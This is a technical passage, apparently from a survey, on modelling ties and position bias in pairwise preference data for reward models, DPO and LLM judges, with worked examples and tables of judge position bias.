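Forced choices also make it impossible to identify how often judges would have declared a tie, as *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves. The 49 to 51 split fits equally well with 50 ties broken in favour of length, or with no ties and slightly more people preferring the long answer.

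Discarding ties keeps the short answer ahead here, but it throws away half the votes, some of them useful. If annotators call an answer and a padded version of it a tie, for example, their votes are evidence that the padding adds no value.

A tie option removes the effect of length only if raters use length just to break ties. If length adds to an answer's appeal in every comparison, it also affects the votes that aren't ties and changes which pairs tie. A long answer that is 0.4 worse than a short one but gains 0.4 from its length will tie with it as often as two equally good answers of equal length would. A model with a tie term but no length term will learn that the long and short answers are equally good.

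### Tie terms in reward models and DPO

Liu and colleagues brought the Rao-Kupper model into reward learning in 2024. Assuming that annotators break ties at random, they calculated the effect of forcing them to choose. In the earlier example, with strengths 3 and 1 and a tie threshold of θ = 3, the stronger item gets 70% of the votes, so the measured log-odds gap is 0.85 when the true gap is 1.10. Random tie-breaking shrinks the gap by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for θ = 3. If annotators share a preference for longer responses, they no longer break ties at random, and the measured gap can be smaller or larger than the true one.

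Their correction for existing datasets seems to adjust the reward gap in the wrong direction. At each training step, it takes the network's current gap, finds the larger gap that random tie-breaking would have shrunk to it, and puts that larger gap into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. But training moves the gap in the loss towards the log-odds of the labels, 0.85 in the example, so the network's own gap ends up at 0.65, even further from 1.10. The loss should contain a shrunken version of the network's gap instead.

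The correction raised accuracy on HH-RLHF from 53.3% to 60.4% for a policy with 160 million parameters. But accuracy depends only on which answer has the higher reward, so this result can't show that the reward gaps are the right size. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, two judge models chose the corrected version's answers over ordinary DPO's 56% and 54% of the time, excluding ties.

Liu and colleagues had no suitable human data with ties, so they used two language models to judge whether the answers in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B labelled 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B labelled 3,553. These were too few to affect training on the whole dataset, so they built smaller sets with a higher share of ties. The tie-aware policy's advantage over ordinary DPO grew with that share. When Llama labelled the ties and Qwen judged the answers, the tie-aware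 policy won more than half the time once ties made up over 20% of the data. It did slightly less well with the roles reversed.

In the same year, Chen and colleagues built both the Rao-Kupper and the Davidson model into DPO, so that a tie label pulls the two answers' rewards together. Ordinary DPO treats one of the tied answers as the winner, so if the current reward gap is 1, it widens the gap with a weight of 0.27. The Rao-Kupper version narrows the gap with a weight of 0.37, and the Davidson version with a weight of 0.12. These figures use Chen and colleagues' settings, under which two answers with equal rewards tie half the time.

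The researchers didn't get their ties from annotators either. For translation, they had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and ranked them by BLEURT, an automatic quality score. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This produced about 16,000 pairs of each kind for Chinese to English and about 800 of each for French to English. For summaries, the researchers trained a policy with DPO on all the data, then counted the pair with the smallest reward gap for each post as a tie. This produced about 14,000 tied pairs.

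Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the policies worse at all three tasks, which supports the common practice of discarding them, as Llama 3's developers did with pairs of similar answers. The tie-aware versions could use the same pairs without this drop in performance, and the added ties kept the policy closer to its starting point. But a tie based on a learned reward inherits the reward's biases. If the first policy favored long summaries, some of its ties would pair a good short summary with a worse long one, and the tie-aware loss would train the policy to treat them as equally good.

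### Ratings instead of a single reward

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single reward with a probability for each rating on a discrete scale. The probability that one answer beats another is the probability that its rating is strictly higher. If two answers each have a 50% chance of a 6 and a 50% chance of a 7, each has a 25% chance of winning, and there is a 50% chance that their ratings are equal.

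The model can therefore represent ties, but its training data contain only winners and losers. The loss falls when the model moves the chosen answer towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom, even if the two are nearly equal. An optional second method adds labels of good, normal or bad, which restrict an answer's rating to part of the scale, so two good answers can both stay near the top.

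The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four reward-model benchmarks without the quality labels and 73.9% with them. GPT-4o, the best earlier model in the comparison, averaged 71.3%. The labels may still make the ratings easier to interpret, but they won't remove a preference for longer responses if the people or models assigning the labels share it.

### Tie rates that depend on the pair

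Ties are common when people vote on a leaderboard. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) analysed 1.37 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models, and 20.4% of the votes were ties. A single tie parameter fitted these votes poorly, so the researchers used a separate one for each pair of models. They built these parameters from a limited set of numbers per model, called factors, which describe how the model's tendency to tie varies with its opponent.

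The table shows the typical error in the predicted number of ties between two models, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. For the last column, the researchers fitted the model to 90% of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Rao-Kupper model | Error on the data used for fitting | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| One tie parameter | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Ten factors per model | 23.1 | 32.1 |
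| Twenty factors per model | 16.8 | 66.4 |

Using ten factors halves the held-out error, but with twenty the model overfits and loses almost all of that gain. Even with ten, the held-out error falls from 54.5 to 26.3 for wins but rises from 29.1 to 38.6 for losses.

Modeling ties hardly changes the rankings. Across the 30 statistical models that Ameli and colleagues compared, including some that ignore ties, the rank correlations were all at least 0.96. A better tie model is therefore useful mainly for predicting ties. Such a model has no terms for length or position, so any preference for long answers remains in the scores.

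### How strong is position bias?

Position can also decide a near-tie. If the order is random, each text has the same chance of coming first, so position favours neither on average. Length always favours the same text, so it damages a reward model more than an equally strong position effect does.

Position bias varies greatly between judge models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, presenting every pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer 50% of the time. The table shows the absolute difference from 50% for six of the judges.

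| Judge model | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Newer and larger models tend to do better, but GPT-5.4 is an exception. Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both scored above 0.95 for consistency across repeated runs.

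An average near 50% can also hide unstable verdicts, because a bias towards the first answer on some pairs cancels a bias towards the second on others. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. Only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order was swapped, so presumably many of the others changed between a win and a tie. The bias was strongest when judges assessed relevance and weakest for naturalness.

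*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds a similar spread in 27 runs in which language models chose between texts. Position decided 8% to 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. Two runs of the same GPT-3.5 selector on the same day chose the first text 11% and 49% of the time, so even an estimate of a single judge's position bias may not hold for its next run.

There is less evidence on how order affects people's choices. *PerSo* (2026) randomised the order of two persuaders and found that 12 of 15 language models chose the first one between 45% and 58% of the time. It also recorded people's choices, but the correct answer was second in most of the examples they saw, so the figures don't isolate the effect of position. Taste tests have found effects in both directions, and voters in some Arena chats favour the answer on the left. A developer using human annotators should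 therefore measure the effect instead of using a figure from judge models.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports Shi and colleagues' finding that position bias in judge models is strongest when the answers are close in quality. As with the whiskies, a constant shift in log-odds would produce this pattern, because it changes more verdicts when the answers are close. An analyst would have to find a larger shift in log-odds for close answers to show that position matters more there.

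### Randomising, swapping or fitting a term

Suppose the better of two answers leads by 0.5 and the judge adds 0.8 to the answer shown first. The table shows the gap an analyst would estimate from many such pairs.

| Method | Verdicts per pair | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer always first, no order term | 1 | 1.30 |
| Random order, no order term | 1 | 0.43 |
| Both orders, discarding disagreements | 2 | 0.69 to 1.00 |
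| Random order, with an order term | 1 | 0.50 |

Randomising is cheap, but it shrinks the gap, as pooling the two orders did earlier.

Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many comparisons. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a common version of this method, which records a win only when the two verdicts agree. If the verdicts are independent, the odds of winning both rather than losing both are the product of the odds in each order, so the log-odds sum to 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0. This cancels the position effect but doubles the quality gap. The ranking stays the same, but a policy trained on the doubled rewards will move further from its starting point unless the developer also doubles the penalty for moving away.

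A judge model that runs without randomness may make the same misjudgment in both orders. If it always does, the better answer wins in both orders only when its perceived lead exceeds the position bias of 0.8, which is the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 0.8. Discarding the pairs where the two orders disagree gives an estimated gap of 0.69, while counting them as ties and fitting the Rao-Kupper model recovers the true gap of 0.5. The tie parameter then measures the judge's position bias, so these ties don't show that the answers are equally good.

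An order term needs only one verdict per pair, provided the dataset records which answer came first. In a reward model, the loss becomes

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + sδ),

where s is +1 if the chosen answer came first and −1 if it came second. The developer fits δ along with the network and drops it afterwards. As in BA-DPO, votes that go against the bias, here wins from second place, then count for more in training.

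The same approach doesn't work for features of the text itself. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adds a position term and text features such as elaborateness to a Bradley-Terry model of judge verdicts. It confirms that comparisons alone can't separate quality from a judge's preference for those features.

### Fitting ties and position together

A choice model from October 2026 treats the decision to name a difference separately from the choice of winner. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, have a judge model describe how two texts differ. For each feature, such as work experience in a cover letter, the judge may favour the first text, favour the second or not mention the feature. If Δ is the first text's lead on that feature, then

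P(mentioned) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

P(first text favoured, if mentioned) = σ(Δ + β).

The term log(2 cosh Δ) is a smooth version of the size of the gap, γ sets how readily the judge mentions the feature, and β is the position effect. With Δ = 0.5, γ = −1 and β = 0.2, the judge mentions the feature 45% of the time. The judge favours the stronger text in 30% of all comparisons where that text comes first and in 26% of those where it comes second.

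Davidson's tie model has the same two-step form, with Δ/2 in place of Δ in the first formula and γ equal to −log ν. The main difference from older models that combine ties with order is that position here affects only the choice of winner, not the probability of a tie. The judge therefore mentions the feature equally often in both orders, which an analyst can check by swapping the texts. The drawback is that the likelihood may have several local maxima, which makes fitting less reliable.

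A judge may also leave out a feature because it didn't seem worth mentioning, so silence isn't quite the same as a tie. In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the fitted values of γ corresponded to values of ν that differed by a factor of about a hundred between features. The method recovered all 16 relevant features the researchers had planted, while a strong language model that read all the letters at once recovered 13. But the researchers had limited the correlation between those features and length, so the test doesn't show that the method can separate quality from length when good letters are also long.

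### When one position term is enough

Arnaudo and colleagues use the same β for every feature. When they gave each feature its own β, the estimates differed significantly, but the median score moved by only 1% of the spread in scores. The order was random, so each letter came first in about half of its comparisons. An error in β therefore raises a letter's score in some comparisons and lowers it in others, and most of the error cancels. In reward-model data, an answer typically appears only once, so such errors can cancel only across similar answers.

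A single position term is not enough when judges differ. In a separate test on student essays, Arnaudo and colleagues found that position effects varied in sign among four judge models and were as large as 2.6. An effect of 2.6 gives the first essay a 93% chance of beating an equally good one. If one judge has a shift of 0.8 and another has a shift of −0.8, a shared term will be close to zero, and the quality gaps estimated from their pooled verdicts will shrink as if there were no position term. *BayesJudge* avoids this by giving each judge model its own position term, and it also includes a tie parameter for each pair of answers.

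The shift may also depend on quality. If it is only larger in close comparisons, averaging the log-odds from the two orders still works. Averaging fails if coming first helps the better answer more than the worse one, as in the earlier example. This could happen if a judge is more impressed by a good answer after reading a bad one. The two orders then give only two log-odds, which aren't enough to determine the quality gap and two different position effects.
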